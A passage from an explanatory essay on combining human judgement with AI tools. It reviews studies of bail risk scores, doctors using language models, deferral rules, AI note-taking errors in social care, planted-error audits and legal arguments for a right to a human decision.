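Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is now an old model and had only the few facts the tool used, so the result does not show how a newer model would do with the full case file.

This trial's results seem to conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than their court's tool, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations without adjusting them. Those recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions and would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases. A tool can rank defendants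 by risk better than a judge does and still produce worse decisions because its cut-off is too low.

Here is an invented example with 100 defendants, 25 of whom would commit a new crime if released on a signature.

| | Must post bail | Of these, would offend | Unnecessary bail | Released and offend | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 14 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
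| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

A study that compares the first and third rows will correctly find that the judge's overrides are poor, and a trial that compares the first and second will correctly find that replacing the judge would not help. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the recommendations improved the judges' decisions, even among cases where the judges and the tool were likely to disagree, so the trial does not show that the judges were good at overruling the tool.

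The two courts also had different tools, judges and choices of bail conditions, which may explain some of the difference. The Dane County results are interim and cover around 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

### Doctors with language models

Complementarity is harder to achieve with language models, because they now often do better than doctors on written medical cases. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores, although the model alone scored much higher. In later trials, language models have helped doctors more.

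In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with theirs. One group first answered using ordinary sources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's assessment and a summary of where it matched their own and where it differed. These doctors scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. A second group used the AI from the start and scored 85%.

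The researchers had told the AI to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. An AI that partly repeats what the doctor has written is less useful as a second opinion, because its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right and the two are more likely to make the same mistake.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, difficult written cases and let them name up to three diagnoses. Some saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving their own answers. In 178 responses the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected 85 of these. Of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong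 suggestion. These doctors missed far more diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, though experiments on automation bias might lead one to expect the reverse.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some of them, a tool followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

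| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62% | 75% | No significant difference from either group |

Everett and colleagues report the AI's score alone as 87% in one part of their preprint and 90% in another. Neither figure was significantly higher than the scores of doctors using the AI. The rows are not comparable because the first trial graded the doctors' reasoning, while the other two counted correct diagnoses.

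In all three trials, doctors did better with the AI than without it, but none of the trials showed that doctors with the AI did better than the AI alone. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial of treatment decisions with similar results. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies also found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed either alone less often than expected.

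These comparisons make the AI look better than it is, because whoever wrote the case has already examined the patient, selected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. In the Madrid trial, even the "AI alone" depended on a doctor, because it received only the conversation, in which the doctor had decided what to ask.

Cusacovich and colleagues found that the tool helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by about 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by about 8 points. They had ranked the cases by how well unaided doctors did on them. This exaggerates the pattern, since some cases will have looked easy only because those doctors were lucky. One of the three authors is also based at the company that makes the tool. Still, the result suggests that showing advice in every case may not be the best way to use the tool.

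Better answers on test cases have not yet led to clear benefits for real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because treatment failed for so few patients, even a trial this large could have missed a modest benefit.

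*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two Nigerian clinics where health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. But the revised plans were on average no closer than the drafts to the diagnoses made by clinic doctors who examined the same patients, and the workers were no better at detecting the conditions for which the researchers had laboratory tests. A service that judged the tool by how often staff used its advice, or how much they liked it, would have wrongly concluded that it improved their decisions.

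### Dividing the cases

In almost all of these studies, the human and the AI worked on the same case, and the human chose between their answers. An alternative is to divide the cases between them. In deferral, the tool passes some cases to a human, who decides without its recommendation.

Suppose an office has 1,000 decisions to make. In the 700 routine cases, the tool is right 90% of the time and the professional 80%. In the other 300, which are unusual, the tool is right 50% of the time and the professional 70%.

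| | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 630 | 150 | 780 |
| Professional alone | 560 | 210 | 770 |
| Perfect division | 630 | 210 | 840 |
| 100 unusual cases stay with the tool | 630 | 190 | 820 |

The professional is slightly worse than the tool overall, but together they get 60 more cases right than the tool alone. She doesn't need to be good at spotting the tool's mistakes, because she never sees its answers. She also handles only 300 cases instead of 1,000, and an overloaded counsellor might value the smaller caseload as much as the gain in accuracy. The example assumes that someone who sees only unusual cases stays as good at them.

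In the last row, the tool fails to recognise 100 of the unusual cases and decides them itself. It gets 50 of these right, where the professional would have got 70, so the total falls by 20. The opposite mistake is to pass routine cases to the professional. If u unusual cases stay with the tool and r routine cases go to the professional,

total right = 840 − 0.2u − 0.1r.

If the tool misses 100 unusual cases and defers 200 routine ones, the total is 800, which is still better than either alone. If it misses 200 unusual cases instead of 100, the total falls to 780, which is no better than using the tool for everything.

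The rule behind the example is to defer a case with record x when

Pr(human right | x) > Pr(tool right | x).

Most tools estimate only something like the right-hand side. A tool that gives a client a 52% chance of finding work is close to guessing, but one that gives 95% is not. The designer can therefore set a minimum level of confidence and send every case below it to a person. Designers can also compare each new record with the ones the tool learned from and send a person any that are incomplete or very different. Counsellors at VDAB, the Flemish employment service, already do something similar when they give priority to clients with too little data for a score. Bokov and colleagues cite work in which a language model system gave more reliable diagnoses when it could decline to answer medical questions it was uncertain about.

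However, low confidence doesn't mean a human would do better. Some cases are uncertain for everybody, and passing them on only adds work. To estimate the left-hand side of the rule, a service needs records of how professionals decided similar cases without the tool and whether they were right. Services that have used a tool for years may no longer have recent records of this kind.

More seriously, a tool can be confident and wrong. At the Allegheny County hotline, the software's false zeros made families with a long history look like families with none. These records looked complete and ordinary, so a rule based on the tool's confidence would probably have left many of these cases with the tool. Deferral can also fail when conditions change, because a tool that learned from an earlier labour market may stay just as confident after the largest local employer closes.

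The former cleaner would probably count as a routine case, because her record is complete and many past clients had similar ones. Her difficulty with reading makes her unusual, but it is private information, and deferral works only for cases that look unusual in the data. If the tool alone handled her case, nobody would have the conversation in which the difficulty might come up.

There is little direct evidence on how well deferral works in practice. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. The average g across those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a substantial loss. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated which risk scores should lead a judge to follow the tool's recommendation and which to ignore it.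 The best rule they found was to follow it only when the scores were relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. The guaranteed improvement in the error rate was only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing cases between a person and a tool achieves little when neither is much better than the other at any recognisable group of cases.

The case for deferral is stronger in radiology. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. Its advice helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but worsened their performance when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the scans on which it is confident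 and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its output only when they were unsure.

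## What must be in place for a human check to catch errors?

When a person and a tool work on the same case, the organisation usually relies on the person to catch the tool's mistakes. For that to happen, the reviewer must have evidence that the tool is wrong, look at that evidence, recognise the mistake and then change the result. In simplified form,

Pr(mistake corrected) = Pr(has evidence) × Pr(looks) × Pr(recognises it) × Pr(acts),

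where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 90%, the reviewer corrects about 66% of the mistakes. If any of them is zero, improving the others achieves nothing, so giving reviewers more time is pointless if they have no evidence to look at.

### Seeing more than the tool's output

A false statement in an AI-written note may look odd enough for a reader to question it, but nothing in the note shows that a fact is missing. Suppose the adviser records her meeting with the 54-year-old former cleaner, and the AI's summary leaves out the cleaner's difficulty with reading. The adviser may remember it because she was there, but her manager and the next adviser will not notice the gap, however carefully they read the summary.

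Auditors in Ontario used simulated conversations between doctors and patients to test 20 AI systems that write up medical appointments. According to TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, a Polish news report on the audit, 17 of the 20 left out key information about the patient's mental health. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Someone reading the notes later might query an unlikely drug, but would have no reason to suspect that the patient had also talked about mental health.

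In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of similar social care tools, which turn recorded conversations into case notes or other documents. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the study in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. The study covered 17 local authorities and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. One social worker's tool had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. The social worker had taken part in the conversation and removed the passage before it reached the client's file.

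Even someone who was present can miss a fault that shows only across many cases, as with the shortlists from a biased hiring tool. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, her article on the institute's study, warns that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries may be harder to spot than a false statement. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested for such bias in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) by giving language models the real care records of 617 people, once with the person's actual gender and once with it swapped. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, so women with the same records seemed to need less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models are now old, so newer tools may behave differently.

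A second reader is of limited use without the original evidence. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that first-line managers there do an extra check that records are personal to the child or family and do not look as though AI wrote them. A manager can judge this from the text, but a well-written false report of suicidal thoughts could pass.

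If the recording is kept, later reviewers can check what the AI wrote against it. In *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, Fradella and White (2026) describe an AI-written Australian police report containing a claim that someone had threatened a woman's life. An officer testing the tool on a past case compared the report with body-camera footage, in which the woman said there had been no threats.

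Clients can also check, because they were there too. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes errors that patients reported to Healthwatch England, which represents users of health services. In one, a scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage, but the AI recorded that the patient had the condition. The adviser would have to go through the former cleaner's summary with her aloud, however, because sending it to her to read would not be a fair check.

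### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. If she writes down her own answer first, she can compare the two, and any disagreement is harder to overlook.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record provisional findings before seeing them. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Deciding first did not make the radiologists slower, but it also did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

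In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to replace in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. They compared ordinary advice and explanations with three designs meant to make people think. Depending on the design, participants decided before seeing the advice, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the design that best prevents these errors.

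Deciding first can also make people stick to a poor answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered puzzles before seeing an AI's prediction. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjustment for whether the AI and the person were right. People were therefore more likely to keep an answer they were confident in, whether it was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first also scored slightly lower than those who used the language model from the start. The model was usually right, so the doctors had less to gain from resisting it.

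The method makes most sense where the professional knows something relevant that the tool doesn't. The former cleaner's adviser could write down what kind of help would suit her client before seeing the digital skills course on the screen. The adviser has less reason to guess the client's chance of finding work before seeing the tool's 30%, because her guess is probably worse and she could cling to it. A social worker who uses AI-written notes could jot down the most important points of a visit before opening the draft, to help her notice omissions. This would take time, though, and nobody appears to have tested it.

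### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, even though explanations are supposed to let a reviewer see why a tool is wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell to about 62% with advice from a deliberately biased model, which might for example diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These explanations highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so they could have exposed the bias, but accuracy was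 still only 64%, and the two-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

An explanation helps more if it makes the answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. If the AI draws its route on the maze, a person can check it by following the line, which is much quicker than solving a hard maze. With these explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers in hard mazes. The explanations made less difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly by themselves, and they also helped less when they were difficult to follow. Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about government in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, arguing that officials may still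 defer to a tool if its explanation takes too much work to verify.

Most explanations of risk scores are harder to check than a route through a maze. If the screen shows that the former cleaner's age and earlier spell out of work lowered her score, the adviser can confirm both facts but can't check the 30% itself. She can use the explanation to spot a wrong input, such as a job missing from the client's history, but not to tell whether the model gives age too much weight.

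Linking each sentence in an AI-written note to the matching moment in the recording would be closer to the maze. A social worker could click on the sentence about suicidal thoughts and find that nobody had mentioned them. The links would not help with omissions, because they cover only what is in the note.

### Time and the effort of correcting

The social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study differed greatly in how long they spent checking. Bruff said some took about two minutes to look for glaring errors and paste the text into the council's system. Others checked it line by line and saved no time. Parker reports that some spent hours, and that it is unclear how much checking is necessary.

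Nobody in the study said that AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what they thought were AI errors in their colleagues' records. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one participant described a child's file that contained wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat. If errors are reaching the files, some people who feel confident about their checks must be wrong.

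Clients are unlikely to know which kind of check they are getting. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that carers judged the process much more favourably when the description mentioned that a social worker had checked the AI's summary, which would be true whether the check took two minutes or two hours.

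*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the effort of correcting an AI's errors. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked them whether the figure was correct. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to supply the right figure after marking one as wrong, so accepting the AI's figure took them less work than rejecting it.

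They scored two kinds of mistake:

undercorrection = wrong figures accepted / all wrong figures

overcorrection = correct figures rejected / all correct figures.

People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both incorrect and correct, so they missed more of its errors. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to disagree without making them less accurate overall. But similar overall accuracy offers little reassurance where missing an error, such as a false report of abuse, does much more harm than making an unnecessary correction.

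Beck and colleagues suggest having one person mark errors and another correct them, so that marking an error takes no more work than accepting the text. The researchers offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to the staff who most wanted the tool. The participants were online workers with no client to worry about, so the results may not apply to a social worker who will see the family again next week.

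Workers also need time to check. *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that the first government guidance on AI for social care in England, published in November 2026, cited a pilot in Swindon in which the time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half. If the 1.5 hours do not include proper checking, part of the saving is not real. Parker argues that services should let social workers keep some of the saved time for checking before they use the rest for extra cases.

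The Greek counsellors have an average of 665 clients each, so even a ten-minute check per client would take 111 hours, or about three working weeks. A service with caseloads this large might do better to check fewer recommendations thoroughly, starting with adverse decisions and incomplete records, than to check all of them quickly.

### Keeping the skill to recognise a mistake

A reviewer with the right evidence and enough time still needs the knowledge to recognise a mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. AI tools may make it harder for professionals to acquire and keep this understanding.

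The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about operators of industrial processes such as chemical plants. Designers automate such work partly because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator has to use them in an abnormal situation, which is likely to be harder than the routine work the machine now does.

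Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had often learned to run it by hand, but the next generation may never get that practice. If the computer makes decisions because it does so better than people, the person watching it may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

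The best-known recent evidence comes from a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

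The fall of six percentage points has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two periods involved different patients, and something else may have changed at the centres. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced. The result also doesn't show whether they had lost skill or just become less attentive when the AI was off. The study measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they notice the AI's mistakes, although a doctor who overlooks a growth can hardly notice that the AI missed it too.

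In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, England's care regulator, the CQC, lists loss of skill among the risks of AI, but there is little evidence on how quickly it happens in work with people. The newer staff at the Allegheny County hotline handled wrong scores about as well as their senior colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, but they still took the calls and searched the records themselves. An AI that writes assessments takes over more of the work that new social workers learn from, and someone who has only edited drafts may not know what questions a good assessment should cover.

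Professionals could keep in practice by doing some randomly chosen cases without the tool. These cases would also give the service the records of unaided decisions it needs for deferral. Nobody has established how many of these cases a social worker or careers adviser would need.

### Freedom to disagree, and finding out who was right

A reviewer who recognises a mistake must be able to change the result without being penalised for it. Some laws require organisations to train reviewers and give them authority, but small features of the software can discourage reviewers from using that authority. If an adviser can accept the recommended digital skills course with one click but must fill in a form and wait for a manager to reject it, the extra work and delay penalise her for disagreeing. The service could ask for a one-line reason whether she accepts or rejects the course, or not ask for one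 at all.

Blame is harder to make equal. Bruff said that social workers accept responsibility for checking AI-written records, but that it is unclear who would answer for a wrong decision based on an AI error. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for such errors. A social worker who expects to take all the blame has reason to check carefully, but also to keep quiet about an error she finds in an old note. Her employer needs to know about it because the tool may have made the same mistake in other files. When the new guidance came out, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children in England, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI.

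Organisations should not reward disagreement for its own sake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an online experiment on how worries about other people's opinions affect the use of AI advice. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while their own answers were right about 25% of the time. The group with stronger worries about their image followed the AI less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points to 78.2%. A manager who praises staff for overruling the tool, whatever the result, could cause the same problem.

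Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right to disagree. Outcomes often arrive too late to teach them much, but some feedback can come sooner. A social worker can learn within days that a client has corrected their own record, or that a colleague who listened to the recording found something missing from the summary. This would show her errors of fact, but not whether she was right to investigate a family.

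### Planted errors and audits

Managers who want to know whether a human check works may look at how often staff accept the tool's recommendations. This number says very little. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that a reviewer rejects, and f the share of right ones that she rejects. Then

agreement rate = 1 − [e × c + (1 − e) × f].

A service can count the left-hand side, but many combinations of e, c and f give the same figure. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong.

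| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Second | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Third | 0 | 50 | 95% |

The first reviewer, who makes no mistakes, has the same agreement rate as the third, who catches no errors. A very high rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study of eight people who made animated sketches with an AI, participants accepted most proposals immediately, but five stepped in at least once. They tended to step in when a correction seemed worth the effort.

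Counting the errors that people catch is more informative. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), researchers in a physics laboratory recorded who introduced and who caught each error when a person worked with several AI agents. For one group of agents, the person caught 12% of the errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. But such a log includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

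An organisation can get around this problem by planting known errors in some of the material that staff review and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener straight away whether they spotted it. A social care service could delete a passage about a client's reading difficulty from a draft note, or add a symptom that nobody mentioned. It would need to test omissions and false statements separately, because staff might be good at catching one and poor at the other.

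If staff catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.14,

so the true rate is probably between 56% and 84%. Forty errors are enough to show that a team misses a substantial share, but five would be far too few to compare one social worker with another.

The planted errors should also be rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half of the notes contain errors could therefore make staff look much more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. The experiment by Beck and colleagues could overstate vigilance for the same reason, since four of the seven figures they scored were wrong.

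Planting too many errors could also make staff distrust a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI tool make one error offered an average of $0.27 to use it, while those who had seen five offered $0.21. Staff should know that tests take place and learn afterwards which errors were planted. A false report of suicidal thoughts must never reach a real client's file, so a service would do best to plant errors in past or fictional cases. If it used current cases, its software would have to remove every planted error before anyone could act on the note.

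Auditors look for the errors a tool actually makes by comparing a random sample of finished notes or decisions, including ones that staff accepted without changes, with the original evidence. A service that investigates only overrides and complaints will miss mistakes that nobody noticed. The auditor should listen to the recording before reading the AI's version. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality if they have all seen the same AI suggestion, because it may have misled them in the same way.

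An audit that finds no serious errors can also leave many undetected. If a share q of all notes contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n notes is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after 100 clean notes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 bad notes out of 10,000. An audit that checks notes one at a time would miss the kind of gender bias that Rickman found.

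No published trials appear to show that planting errors for staff to catch, having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation, or having them practise regularly without the tool reduces wrong decisions in social work, careers guidance or hiring. The evidence on AI explanations also comes mainly from medicine and online experiments. Even so, 79% of the English councils that responded to a survey in late 2025 were using AI in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, according to Mondaq's *Children’s Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*. Bruff said that councils' evaluations of transcription tools tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of records. A council that already measures time saved could also have someone compare a random sample of 100 notes with the recordings.

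## Should a human decide even where the tool is more accurate?

Suppose an employment service has to decide 1,000 applications for a training grant. Its tool alone would get 150 wrong, while its advisers, who see the tool's recommendation but can overrule it, would get 200 wrong. Letting the advisers decide would give 50 more people the wrong decision, so the service would need a reason other than accuracy to do it.

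Lawyers discuss such reasons as grounds for a right to a human decision, meaning a right to have a person, rather than a wholly automated process, decide one's case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the main arguments and concludes that none justifies a general right. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version has failed at everything people wanted from it, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. He would like the law to support human agency in other ways. The arguments Huq examines may still justify requiring a human decision in some cases.

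### Judging a person on her own case

Individual justice is the idea that whoever decides a case should assess it on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. He explained in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that a trained model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Adding features makes these groups smaller, but the model still treats the 54-year-old former cleaner as one of the people whose recorded features match hers.

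Many people share this intuition. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed participants invented automated decisions with different kinds of explanation. One participant objected to a bank refusing a man a loan after comparing him with other borrowers: "He isn't the same person." Participants who saw several kinds of explanation judged decisions less just when the explanation pointed to a similar past case than when it described how different details would have changed the result.

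More data may not enable the tool to recognise the exceptions. In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* (2018), Binns argues that the necessary data may never exist, for example on how high-risk prisoners would have behaved if released.

A more serious objection is that people generalise too. The adviser hears that the former cleaner has difficulty reading and infers, from other poor readers' struggles with written material, that the digital skills course would not suit her. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) and attributes the lower accuracy of many individual assessments to each assessor's own way of choosing and weighing the facts. Liu and Liang (2020) add that statistical evidence can support a conclusion more strongly than evidence that seems to be about the individual. *Do Judges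 Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) presents evidence that judges and other experts may even act much like simple algorithms.

This objection shows that human judgement also relies on generalisation. Private information is still a good reason to let an adviser override the tool in a particular case, but a much weaker reason to have a person decide every case, including those where no such information has come up.

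In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen gives a different version of the argument, that even a highly personalised statistical prediction can be objectionable because it rests on how other people behaved. She discusses Charles Shonubi, whom an American court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The court estimated the total he had smuggled by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. After an appeal court rejected this estimate, prosecutors supported it with statistics on other smugglers caught at the same airport. The appeal court rejected this too, because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi.

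Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to distinguish two kinds of evidence. If a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, its absent owner can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen is relying on observation instead. If the screen was actually red, the owner was just unlucky, but something must have gone wrong when the friend looked. Huq thinks the difference may matter when a court decides whether someone committed an offence, but not when an official predicts what someone will do.

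People, not software, presented the statistics to the court in Shonubi's case, so having a human decide would not have removed the objection. Jorgensen's own solution is to restrict which facts may count: she would allow predictions in criminal justice if people can know which facts count against them and can deliberately avoid those facts, and if any unavoidable burdens are shared fairly. An employment service that applied her test to sanctions could not hold the former cleaner's age against her, whether a tool or an adviser made the decision.

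### A chance to give reasons

A client may know something that would alter the decision, or have a reason why the usual rule should not apply to her. Being heard means being able to tell this to someone who can change the decision. The legal scholar Koulu, in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, writes that people consider the human encounter in legal decisions essential to feeling heard.

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one found the error until one conscientious official looked into it.

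Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that a general right to human review would reduce the number of mistakes. People the tool correctly refused will also appeal, and the reviewer may believe some of them. Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. If the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals she reviews and 10% of the correct ones, she corrects 40 mistakes but makes 45 new ones.

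| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 |
| Appeal | 50 | 450 |
| Reversed on appeal | 40 | 45 |

The review corrects 40 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 105. The review may still be worthwhile if leaving an eligible family without housing is worse than helping one that doesn't qualify. Huq would reply that a home given to the wrong family is no longer available to another family in need. He also expects people with more money and education to appeal more often, whether or not they have a good case.

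New reasons also make no difference under some rules. If the speed limit is 50, a driver who was doing 70 gains nothing by explaining how carefully he drove. His explanation would matter under a rule to "drive reasonably". When the law specifies in advance which facts matter, an applicant needs a way to correct the record, which might not require a person.

A meeting with an official doesn't necessarily protect a client's dignity either. Huq points out that people may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them quickly or dislikes them, and that some would find a machine less humiliating. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

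He would prefer to audit and improve the tool, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. But an audit might fix the background check for later applicants and still leave Taylor without a home. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems. The argument about being heard supports this right better than it supports a right to a human decision. Taylor needed someone to consider her evidence and correct the result, whether a person or a machine had made the first decision.

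A human signature does not guarantee that a person has carefully considered the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the department would investigate the discrepancy. The plan was meant to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes, which would leave very little time to consider what the claimant said at the hearing.

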